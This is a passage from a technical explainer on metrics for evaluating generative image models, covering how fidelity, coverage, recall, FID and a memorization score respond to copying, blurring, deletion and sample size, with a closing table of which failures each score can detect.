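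The real scans' coverage of 0.970 agrees with the expected value of 0.969. The diffusion model's images are fairly close to the real scans by the fidelity measure but cover far fewer of the real scans, a difference that would not have been visible in a single number.

The memorization score followed the share of added copies closely, with an average error of 0.008. But new real scans score about 0.5, because the threshold is a median. A perfect generator and one that copies half its images would therefore get nearly the same score, so a high score does not prove copying. The diffusion model scored 0.010, which shows that it rarely reproduced the 500 reference scans. But it trained on 38,781 scan slices, and the test could miss copies of the others.

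Copying also makes coverage look better. Replacing 50 of the 500 generated images with copies raised coverage from 0.384 to 0.674, so 145 more real scans were covered, almost three for each copy.

A slight fault shared by all the generated images could move them outside the balls around the real scans, so a coverage of 38% does not mean that 62% of the kinds of scan are missing. When Nishankar and colleagues blurred real scans with a radius of two pixels, precision fell to 0.006, although every scan was still represented.

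Their test of mode dropping has a similar limitation. They deleted generated images at random instead of removing one kind. With 80% deleted, coverage fell from 0.384 to 0.152 while recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308, because the remaining images were farther apart and the balls around them grew. This shows that recall depends on sample size, but not that it fails to drop when a kind of image is missing. When Vashist and colleagues removed whole classes and kept the sample size constant, recall fell as it should.

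FID also depends on sample size. Nishankar and colleagues found that the diffusion model's FID fell from 169.5 with 25 images to 67.3 with 500, while their fidelity score stayed between 0.072 and 0.075.

The evidence for using three different layers is mixed. The memorization score recovered the share of copies at every layer, so that test doesn't support choosing layer 9 over the others. Deleting images also lowered coverage at every layer, but by only 0.038 at layers 10 and 11, compared with 0.232 at layer 4.

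### Which of the four failures can each score detect?

| Score | Unrealistic images | Copying | Too few distinct images | Missing kinds or wrong proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Yes, but mixed with other faults | No | Only in severe cases | Yes, mainly for common kinds |
| Precision and density | Partly; large balls can hide defects | No | No | No |
| Recall | Not separately | No | Sometimes, as duplicates shrink the balls | Missing kinds, but not reliably wrong proportions |
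| Coverage | Not separately | No | Only in severe cases | Missing kinds, and partly wrong proportions |
| M3 memorization | No | Yes, if compared with the score of new real images | No | No |

When recall or coverage is low, the real images that lie outside the balls can help identify the cause. If most show people with glasses, the generator probably has trouble with glasses. If they look like a random selection of faces, the cause is more likely to be a defect shared by all the generated images.
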